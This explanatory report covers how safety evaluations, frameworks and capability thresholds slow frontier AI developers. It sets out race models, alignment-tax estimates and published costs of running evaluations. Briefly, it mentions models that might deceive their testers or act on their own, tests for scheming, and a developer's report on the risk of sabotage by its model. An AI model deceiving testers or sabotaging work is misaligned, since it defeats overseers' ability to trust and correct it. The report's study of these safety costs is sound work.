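# How safety evaluation costs and safety standards affect the speed of frontier AI developers

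## How a model gets from training to release, and where safety work can slow it

Frontier developers, also called labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They also run safety evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model has a dangerous ability, whether it behaves badly, and whether users can get past its safeguards. Many of them have promised to hold a model back if it proves dangerous and their protections fall short. All this takes staff, computing power and time, and a developer that waits for test results may fall behind one that doesn't. How far behind it falls depends a great deal on when in the model's development it has to wait.

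### From pretraining to release

Work on a new model starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. The pretrained model is knowledgeable but hard to use, because it continues text instead of following instructions. Developers fix this in post-training. They usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Some scores are based on human preferences, while in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer. Reinforcement learning makes models better behaved but also more capable, so a dangerous ability that the pretrained model didn't show can appear at this stage.

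During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Employees may start using a promising checkpoint in their own work, including developing the next model, long before the public hears of it. Safety evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model fail or do harm) take place during or after this internal use. The developer then adds safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and systems that monitor use, and releases the model. OpenAI described much the same order in its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, including tests for biological, chemical and cyber abilities before deployment.

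In practice, developers finish outside testing at different stages. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of developers, *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company reported finishing its outside tests for scheming and cyberattack skills before broad internal use of its model, while another reported finishing its outside tests only afterwards.

How much testing a model needs also depends on its capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice from the developers' industry body, most models below the frontier need only automated comparisons with older models already judged safe. If a model looks close to a dangerous level, testers move on to expert-led exercises, and sometimes to trials in which novices attempt part of a simulated attack with and without the model's help.

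The kind of danger determines how early a developer has to test for it. Misuse by people with few resources becomes a serious risk only when many people can use the model, so those tests can wait until close to release. A model that might act on its own, deceive its testers or be stolen for a hostile state is a risk while it is still in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, takes this approach. The company isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour during internal use, and adds protection against large-scale misuse at release.

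### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a document in which a company states which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. As the UK government described the idea in 2023, a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific protections at each one, and is prepared to pause development or deployment if those protections are missing. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and 11 other companies followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

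The promises differ in whether they cover halting deployment, development or both, which matters for speed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of all twelve frameworks by a nonprofit that evaluates models, lists nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development.

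A test result can delay a model's release, internal use or training if it shows that the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to create a known threat. OpenAI can continue developing that model under tighter security, but it can't release it without strong safeguards against misuse. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before using it on a large scale inside the company. If a model reaches Critical in any area, OpenAI commits to halt further development until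 it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

People still make the decision. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff write up the test results in a Capabilities Report and the protections in a Safeguards Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

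OpenAI's Astra model was the first test of these rules at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber ability. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. OpenAI had already tightened its monitoring in August, when it only suspected this.

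Uncertainty can add work, because if testers can't show that a model falls short of a threshold, the developer has to keep testing or build the safeguards anyway. Anthropic (2026) faced a similar problem in February, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research. The company said that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked, so it also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on that judgement alone. Better tests might spare a developer some of this work, though they might also confirm that the model is dangerous.

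Companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its framework in February 2026, after METR's count. OpenAI has said it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and this statement drew criticism when Fortune (2025) reported on it.

### Weaker, dearer or later

Researchers call the extra burden of making a model safe the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* includes money, developers' time, computing power and lost performance, all measured against building the same system without the safety work.

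Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided these burdens into three kinds in a 2022 post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to use. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a similar split between performance, cost and date.

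Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computing power a safer model needs to match the original. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30% (Leike's post gives 40%, which counts all four answers instead of the three extra ones). The tax can also be negative. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

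Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that the development tax for InstructGPT was between 5% and 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. Most of that didn't depend on the size of the model, so alignment costs need not rise in proportion to training costs. The alignment pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3, but by 2022 OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse code and data.

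These estimates come from one insider, were made before any company had a safety framework, and cover alignment training more than tests for dangerous abilities. They still suggest that a delay can shrink a lot with practice. However, Leike was cautious about extending the trend, because at some point more capable models will need different techniques, and a faster version of the old pipeline won't help with those.

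Developers can also reduce delay by adding extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies that install safeguards strong enough for the whole range of plausible test results, then finish the detailed testing during a limited deployment. Some customers get the model sooner, but they may face more refusals, and the company may spend money on protection it turns out not to need. The release date doesn't reflect most of these drawbacks.

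### Why a late release need not mean slow development

If a lab tests each new model for a month while training its successor, the public gets every model a month later than it could have, but the time between models and the rate at which the lab's best model improves stay the same. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from customers in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Writing in the Chinese business press, Lü (2026) points out in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* that this did not mean competition over capability had stopped.

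Safety testing can delay a release by less than the time the tests take, because other release work, such as preparing servers and building the product, can happen at the same time. If both start when training ends, testing delays the release only by the time it continues after the other work is done. For example, if testing takes three weeks and the other work takes two, testing delays the release by one week. If the other work takes four weeks, testing causes no delay.

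Development slows when testing becomes a blocking step, one that later work must wait for. Let C be the normal length of a cycle, from the start of one training run to the start of the next, and let D be the extra time the next run has to wait. Without the wait the lab gets through 1/C model generations a week, and with it 1/(C + D). The share of its pace that it loses is

1 − C/(C + D) = D/(C + D).

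Suppose a lab has a 17-week cycle and testing takes three weeks. If the next run can't start until testing is finished, the lab's pace falls by 3/20, or 15%, from about 3.1 runs a year to 2.6. If the next run starts during testing, D is zero and the pace of training doesn't change, although the release may still slip by up to three weeks.

The lengths here are illustrative but plausible. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical self-improvement is a jump between model generations, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "e.g., sped up to just 4 weeks". That implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum says its middle grade of assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first findings look worrying.

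D is the waiting time, which can be much shorter than the tests. If engineers need two weeks between runs anyway to prepare data and code, three weeks of testing adds only one week of waiting, and the loss of pace falls to 1/18, or under 6%. The loss is also smaller if the tests block only some runs. A three-week wait in one cycle out of four reduces the pace over the four cycles by about 4%.

A blocking test of fixed length slows a lab more as its development cycles get shorter. In a lab that had reached OpenAI's four-week generation, a three-week blocking test would extend each cycle to seven weeks, cutting the pace by 3/7, or 43%. As early as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it could develop and deploy better models more often than ever, and that it needed evaluations suited to the faster pace.

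The formula crudely assumes that every generation is an equal step forward and that waiting is idle time. Researchers can use a pause to improve their data or try ideas on small models, so in that respect it overstates the loss. It also leaves out the slower effects of a late release. Leike pointed out that each day of delay costs a company sales, and less revenue can eventually mean fewer chips. Tests may also take computing power and engineers away from training. And if researchers rely on the newest model to write code for its successor, a rule that delays internal use slows them down even when no training run is formally on hold.

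Some blocking steps now happen during training. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The time needed to prepare these documents counts towards D unless a lab can prepare them while the run continues.

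### What kinds of evidence exist

Measuring directly how much safety standards slow a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic would require a second lab with the same staff, chips and ideas but no such standards, and none exists. Leike's post gives a small example of the problem. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter protections than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were adopted more widely. But the products also differed in several other ways, and Leike called the link "only correlation".

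The available evidence on how much safety work delays releases is less direct. Theorists have modeled races in which caution slows developers down. These analyses can help show when caution would make a developer lose its lead, but the answer depends on how much the theorist assumes caution slows development. Researchers can measure what an evaluation costs to run, sometimes to the dollar. An expensive test may still delay nothing if it runs overnight while other work continues. Records of how long testers had a model before release are more direct evidence, but a testing period may be short because the launch date was fixed, and the records seldom show whether other work was waiting for the tests to finish.

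Experiments on cheaper and faster tests allow proper comparisons, but a faster test shortens the schedule only if the old one was holding something up. Outside estimates of the cost of safeguards depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Announced delays to training and release are the most direct evidence, but they are few, companies describe them in their own words, and a delay that a company attributes to safety may also have had other causes. Comparisons between cautious and less cautious developers have the DALL·E 2 problem on a larger scale, since the developers also differ in money, talent and computing power. Estimates of what legal rules would cost tend to count staff hours and fees, which don't show whether the rules would delay a model.

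## Theoretical models of a race in which care costs time

In models of an AI race, each developer decides how careful to be, knowing that its rivals face the same decision, and the theorist solves for the equilibrium. The models are most useful for asking whether developers would be safer or go faster if safety work took less time.

### Racing to the Precipice

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

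A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, all the teams have similar capability, and a slightly less careful team can easily win.

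Suppose two teams know nothing about either team's capability, and both have chosen safety level s. One considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε.

1. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ.
2. Winning gives it s on average, and losing gives it s(1 − e), so winning is worth se more than losing. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εse/µ.
3. It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected loss is ε/2.

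A team gains by cutting safety as long as se/µ is greater than 1/2, so both teams keep cutting until s = µ/(2e). If µ is at least 2e, neither team gains by cutting, and both choose complete safety. Either outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With µ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each would do twice as well if both chose complete safety, but neither can bring that about alone.

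With n teams the formula becomes s = µ/(en). Enmity lowers safety because it makes winning more valuable. Extra teams lower safety because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

The result also changes if every team knows every other team's capability, because the leader then only has to worry about the team in second place. If the leader sets its safety at s and leads in capability by Δ, the second team must set its safety at s − Δ or lower to overtake, so its AI would work with probability at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader chooses that maximum, so a larger lead allows more safety.

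The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The pattern has exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. When both µ and enmity are low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

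Reducing the speed a team loses for a given level of safety has the same effect as raising µ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets a higher µ as meaning that a team is likely to give up a smaller proportion of its score for a given level of safety. Suppose the loss halves, so that the score becomes c − s/2. The same team wins as if the score were 2c − s, which is the original race with µ doubled. Teams therefore choose twice as much safety and give up as much speed as before. Further reductions make them faster only after they reach s = 1.

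### When labs spend the saving on performance

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe reached a less encouraging result in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version of their safety-performance tradeoff model and discussed the model in a post, *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*.

In this model, a company chooses a point on a curve that gives the best performance available at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so the company can build a safer AI with the same performance or a more capable AI with the same risk as before. Economists call the second response risk compensation. It usually cancels only part of the safety benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets, but competition between AI companies can make it cancel the whole benefit of a breakthrough.

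A simplified version shows how. Let p be an AI's performance, and suppose the AI is safe with probability 1 − kp, where k is the rate at which danger grows with performance. Two labs compete, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. A lab gets nothing if it loses or if its AI fails. If its rival's performance is q, it chooses p to maximise

p/(p + q) × (1 − kp).

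In the model, an AI with performance p fails with probability kp, where k is the risk per unit of performance. When the labs perform equally well, a 1% increase in one lab's performance raises its chance of winning by 0.5% and lowers the chance that the AI is safe by kp/(1 − kp) percent, both in relative terms. The two effects balance when kp = 1/3, so the AI fails a third of the time whatever k is. If researchers halve k, both labs double their performance and the risk stays the same.

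Now suppose that no lab can push p above 1, a limit that Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary. At k = 1/2, the labs choose p = 2/3 and the risk is a third. If research lowers k to 1/3, they move up to p = 1 and the risk is still a third. If it lowers k to 1/6, they would choose p = 2 without the limit, but they stay at p = 1 and the risk falls to a sixth. Modeling Cooperation's own chart shows the same pattern, in which small safety insights don't reduce the risk and larger ones start to reduce it once companies reach the boundary.

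Making safety easier to achieve therefore reliably lowers risk if the labs are already building the most capable AI they can, as careless labs might be. Modeling Cooperation lists three other cases in which it can help: when the safety insight doesn't scale with performance, when only the leader gets the insight, and when the laggard gets it while the leader is already building the most capable AI it can. Making safety easier may not help if the labs are already fairly careful and the improvement is small, because they can still raise performance. It can even increase total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to apply in practice.

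The two models give different results because they represent a safety advance differently. In the 2013 model, the advance makes each week of safety work achieve more, so a team that skips a week loses more protection than before and is less tempted to cut corners. In the safety-performance model, the advance makes extra performance less dangerous, so teams are more tempted to pursue it. Both kinds of advance are plausible. A faster version of an existing test looks more like the advance in the 2013 model, while a method for controlling more powerful AI looks more like the one in the safety-performance model.

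### Two labs, three months apart

Suppose a careful lab is three months ahead of its rival and won't release a system until it has met a safety standard that the rival ignores. If meeting the standard takes six weeks, the careful lab still releases about six weeks before its rival. If it takes four months, the careful lab releases a month after its rival.

Now suppose that researchers halve the time needed to meet the four-month standard. The careful lab can do the same work in two months and release a system as safe as before, a month ahead of its rival. Or it can still spend four months, do twice as much safety work, and finish a month behind. It could also use the spare month to train a more powerful system, but a standard designed for the weaker system may then offer less protection.

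Whether the quicker standard improves safety depends on what the lab would have done without it. A lab determined to be first would have had to skip at least a quarter of the four-month process. Halving the time lets that lab complete every check and still take the lead. A lab that would have met the standard anyway gains only time, unless it chooses to test more.

Halving the time needed to meet the standard changes who finishes first only if it originally took between three and six months. If it took less than three, the lab would have kept its lead anyway, and if it took more than six, the lab still loses it. The example assumes nothing else would have delayed the release, and it covers only the order of release, not the pace of research.

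### Shared prizes and paying customers

In the 2013 model, one team wins everything. Gan (2026) relaxes this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where three labs choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. A one-year lead multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The prize is half of the labs' total value, and they split the other half evenly whoever wins. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all of the value, including the prize.

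In Gan's baseline, the labs put half their computing power into capability research and take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the prize depends half as strongly on arriving early, they put only 8% of their computing power into capability research and take about 29 months. Labs can therefore be much more cautious in a market where a late product can still do well.

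Gan also models a 25% increase in the productivity of safety research. If the labs kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead they raise their research share to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. By Gan's formula, the faster pace shortens the 18 months to about 17. Across this and larger improvements, the faster pace cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. None of the gain is lost in the 2013 model, while all of it can be lost in the safety-performance model.

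In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share a market in proportion to their speed, but customers may find out that a developer ignored safety and refuse its product. If customers never found out, a careless developer that works 1.5 times as fast as its only rival would get 60% of the market, and the careful rival would get 40%. A one-in-three chance of being found out lowers the careless developer's expected share to 40%, the same share the careful rival would get if the carelessness went undiscovered.

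Customers can also pay for safety directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots, that can pay the developer of the underlying AI to do extra safety training. A travel agency will pay to prevent failures that cost it money, but it has little reason to pay for tests of whether the same AI could help someone build a weapon, and those tests are the most likely to delay a frontier release.

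### When safety doesn't cost speed

Most race models assume that taking care slows developers down. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, developers that follow safety procedures pay a cost and also move more slowly than those that don't. Real safety work sometimes doesn't reduce performance, as with InstructGPT, or doesn't add time, as with a test that runs alongside other launch work. If no safety work reduced performance or added time, every team in the 2013 model would choose complete safety.

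More efficient safety work also frees staff and chips, and theorists disagree about how labs would use them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that divide their spending between safety and performance. It finds that cheaper computing power makes a race between similar labs safer only if safety improves faster than performance as computing power grows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that extra resources for each firm always bring powerful AI sooner, but that their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few competitors, richer firms may spend enough of the extra on safety to reduce the danger, according to UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the paper.

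### Rivals that respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. By contrast, the two-lab example keeps the rival's pace fixed, and teams in the 2013 model choose their safety once. A firm's top speed is 1, and safety knowledge advances at a slower speed g. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Firms that "pace" stay level with safety knowledge, so they develop at speed g.

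Suppose the disaster risk is a constant rate λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing can't last, because either firm would gain by racing. If λ is above (1 − g)α, constant racing can't last, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while. Between these two thresholds, the firms may settle into either pattern, depending on what each expects of the other.

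With α = 2 and β = 1, a safety speed of 1/2 puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, so at a risk of 0.6 the firms might race or pace. If safety research speeds up to 3/4, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and constant racing is no longer stable at that risk. Faster safety research encourages restraint here because a firm gives up less growth by pacing. It also lets a pacing firm develop at three quarters of full speed instead of half. This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect safety research to shrink the delay. However, if safety knowledge starts too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing.

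In the 2013 model, teams choose only once, and knowing a close rival's strength pushes them to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh find the reverse when firms can respond to each other, because each must see that the other has slowed down before it can safely do the same. Secret internal systems make that harder to see. If safe development runs at half speed, a firm that secretly races for six months can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that two firms can keep racing until disaster if monitoring is slow and noisy, or if they don't trust each other to be rational.

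There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one but raised the player's risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had, and those who were behind chose it more often than those ahead. However, the researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed, and the effect of race position was significant in only some of their analyses. The players were also not running companies, so this is weak evidence about what a lab would do.

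### Rules that bind every lab

If both labs in the two-lab example had to meet the same four-month standard, the careful one would keep its three-month lead. A shared rule can therefore slow everyone without changing who is ahead. In Gan's baseline, if one of the three labs slows almost to a stop on its own, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to only 57%, because its rivals slow down only partly. If all three follow the same rule, it falls to 6%.

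Theorists disagree about how much one lab can slow the race by itself. According to UChicago Harris, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that if a firm can credibly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is large enough compared with what labs keep when they lose. Otherwise, they speed up. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which treats regulation as a minimum level of investment in safety, warns that a rule for all labs can also backfire if the minimum is weak.

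### The size of the real cost

None of these papers measures how much time a lab loses by taking care. In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit by definition, and neither unit corresponds to weeks or dollars. Gan's model uses months, but the 18-month period and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research, and describes the targets as illustrative. The labs in that model never wait for a test result, so the 26–34% of the safety gain that they give back can't be converted into a shorter testing period.

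Some theorists make factual claims about the cost. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats safety work as a tax on computing power and time, and argues that American and Chinese developers are keeping that tax as low as they can. Part of its evidence is that major labs have closed safety teams. The closures may reflect the labs' priorities, but they don't show how many weeks those teams' work added to a release.

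## What safety evaluations cost to run

Theorists who model AI races have to assume a cost for caution, but testers can measure at least part of it, and many have published what they spent. Most of the published figures are for tests of general ability, such as programming or scientific research, but testers run evaluations for dangerous abilities in much the same way. For a frontier developer, the computing usually costs well under 1% of what it cost to train the model, except in tests that involve very long tasks or very rare failures. Outside testers have far less money and can run short even on ordinary tests.

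### The cost formula

The computing cost of an evaluation is

tasks × repeats × tokens per run × price per token × elicitation settings × checkpoints.

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and companies charge by the token. Elicitation settings are different ways of running the same model, such as giving it more time to reason or using a different scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. The number of checkpoints matters because a careful developer tests the model at several stages of training.

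Testers also pay to build the tasks, to have people attempt them for comparison (a human baseline), and to have experts or other models grade the results.

The cost of an evaluation can grow quickly even if no tasks are added, because the numbers of repeats, elicitation settings and checkpoints multiply. If 200 tasks cost $2 each per run, one pass costs $400. Running every task eight times in each of three elicitation settings, on each of five checkpoints, would cost $48,000.

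Testers need to repeat tests because a model's results can vary from run to run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Ghosh, Mai and colleagues, 2026), which collects many of the published prices, cites a customer-service test on which an agent succeeded 60% of the time on a single run but only 25% of the time when it had to succeed in all eight runs. The research group Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on two of its question-answering tests and eight times on a third.

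### From exam questions to agents

Older tests asked a model a list of questions and scored each answer. In 2022, running HELM, a Stanford collection of 42 such tests, on one commercial model cost between $85 and $10,926. Stanford spent about $100,000 to test 30 models. Tests of this kind can still be expensive, because newer models reason at length before they answer. In June 2026, running a single test on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost about $2,200, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models.

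In an agent evaluation, the model works through each task in many steps and often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in programming, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

Costs varied widely around that average. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. Costs also depended on the scaffold. On one web navigation test, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, and GPT-5 with another scored 42% for $171. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median price of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800, but a single benchmark could cost as much as $2,829.

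Tests of research ability cost more because the model often has to train other models. *PaperBench* (2025), an OpenAI test, has models try to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. A 12-hour attempt by OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading by a smaller model, o3-mini, added $66 per paper and brought the total to $9,320, which Ghosh and colleagues round up to about $9,500. Grading with o1 would have cost $830 per paper, about twice as much as the attempt itself, and would have been barely more accurate.

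These are the prices for one complete pass:

| Test | What one pass involves | Price |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One commercial model, 42 sets of questions | $85–$10,926 |
| RE-Bench | One agent, seven research engineering tasks of up to eight hours | $140–$840, chips only |
| MLE-bench | One agent, 75 machine learning competitions of 24 hours each | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 papers to replicate | About $9,500 |
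| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models, nine benchmarks | About $40,000 |

Chips account for about half the cost of running MLE-bench, so counting only tokens would miss much of the cost of testing whether a model can automate AI research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a measure METR has developed that includes the model, the computing power for its experiments and human labour.

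### Longer tasks and bigger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published some of the clearest prices for safety tests specifically. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual for hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and its runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular allowed 1,000 steps per run. Its easier tasks averaged under $1 per run and most of the others averaged up to $20, though a few approached $100.

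Smaller token budgets would have saved money but missed some dangerous capabilities. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it past a capability threshold.

The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so finding a model's limit gets steadily more expensive. In AISI's illustration, using 25 times as many tokens raises the success rate by 25 percentage points. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per run, which would cost about $250 instead of $10 at AISI's average price.

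Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that a task that takes a skilled person twice as long needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. No model could finish a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. AISI measured this relationship only on hacking and software tasks. On a health test, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget, so token use won't grow this way for every safety evaluation.

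Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, indicates what very long tasks cost. Models rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251, work that Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. A run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI now ranks models on 30 tasks with three runs each. Those 90 runs would cost about $23,000 at $251 each and $234,000 at $2,600 each. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because Epoch AI now stops runs after seven days.

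Stronger models can cost more to test, even on the same tasks. Citing an AISI paper, Bowley reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that Claude Opus 4.6's best run on a simulated network attack used 100 million tokens and cost about $80. Anthropic charged five times as much per token for Claude Mythos, so a run of the same length would have cost about $400.

Testing can also become more expensive even when list prices fall. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 cost Artificial Analysis $3.76 per task, 20% more than its predecessor, although Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored text by 75%. The newer model wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. Its highest effort setting used 11 times as many tokens as its lowest and raised its score from 58 to 66. A tester looking for a dangerous ability has to pay for those eight points, even though a company choosing a model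 for office work might decide not to.

The upper end of a model's ability is often the most expensive to measure. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to estimate that GPT-5 costs $13 per hour of human work it replaces on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and $120 per hour on tasks that take two hours. That is about $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one. Ord suspects that the chart overstates OpenAI's prices, perhaps severalfold, but that would affect both figures.

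Shorter safety tests are still cheap. *SecProbe* (2026) budgets about $5,000 to test nine models with two scaffolds on 353 security tasks, or $0.79 per run. *Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests how safely agents behave when helping with everyday tasks, reports a cost of $50 to $500 per model for about 1,000 runs. But its token counts and prices imply $1,050 for the most expensive model, or about $1 per run.

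### Tasks, human baselines and unpublished software flaws

People can cost more than computing power. RE-Bench used 71 attempts by human experts as its baseline. If each attempt took the full eight hours and experts were paid $120 an hour, the rate for a software engineer in METR's chart, the baseline would have cost about $68,000. That is at least 80 times the price of the chips for one pass by a model.

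METR's David Rein gave a similar estimate for another set of tasks in episode 47 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026). He thought the human baselines had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. Creating the tasks cost even more. Many baseline attempts also go unused. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) kept 286 of about 460 attempts, after removing failures, attempts with problems such as the use of banned AI tools, and attempts at tasks outside the study.

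The cost of a human baseline is proportional to the length of the tasks. At $120 an hour, paying people to make three attempts at each of 100 eight-hour tasks costs $288,000. If each task takes a working month of 160 hours, the baseline costs about $5.8 million. The actual cost would probably be higher, because long tasks need more specialised people, who charge more and fail more often.

METR already needs longer tasks. Most of the tasks in its original measurements took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure models that could handle tasks longer than 16 hours.

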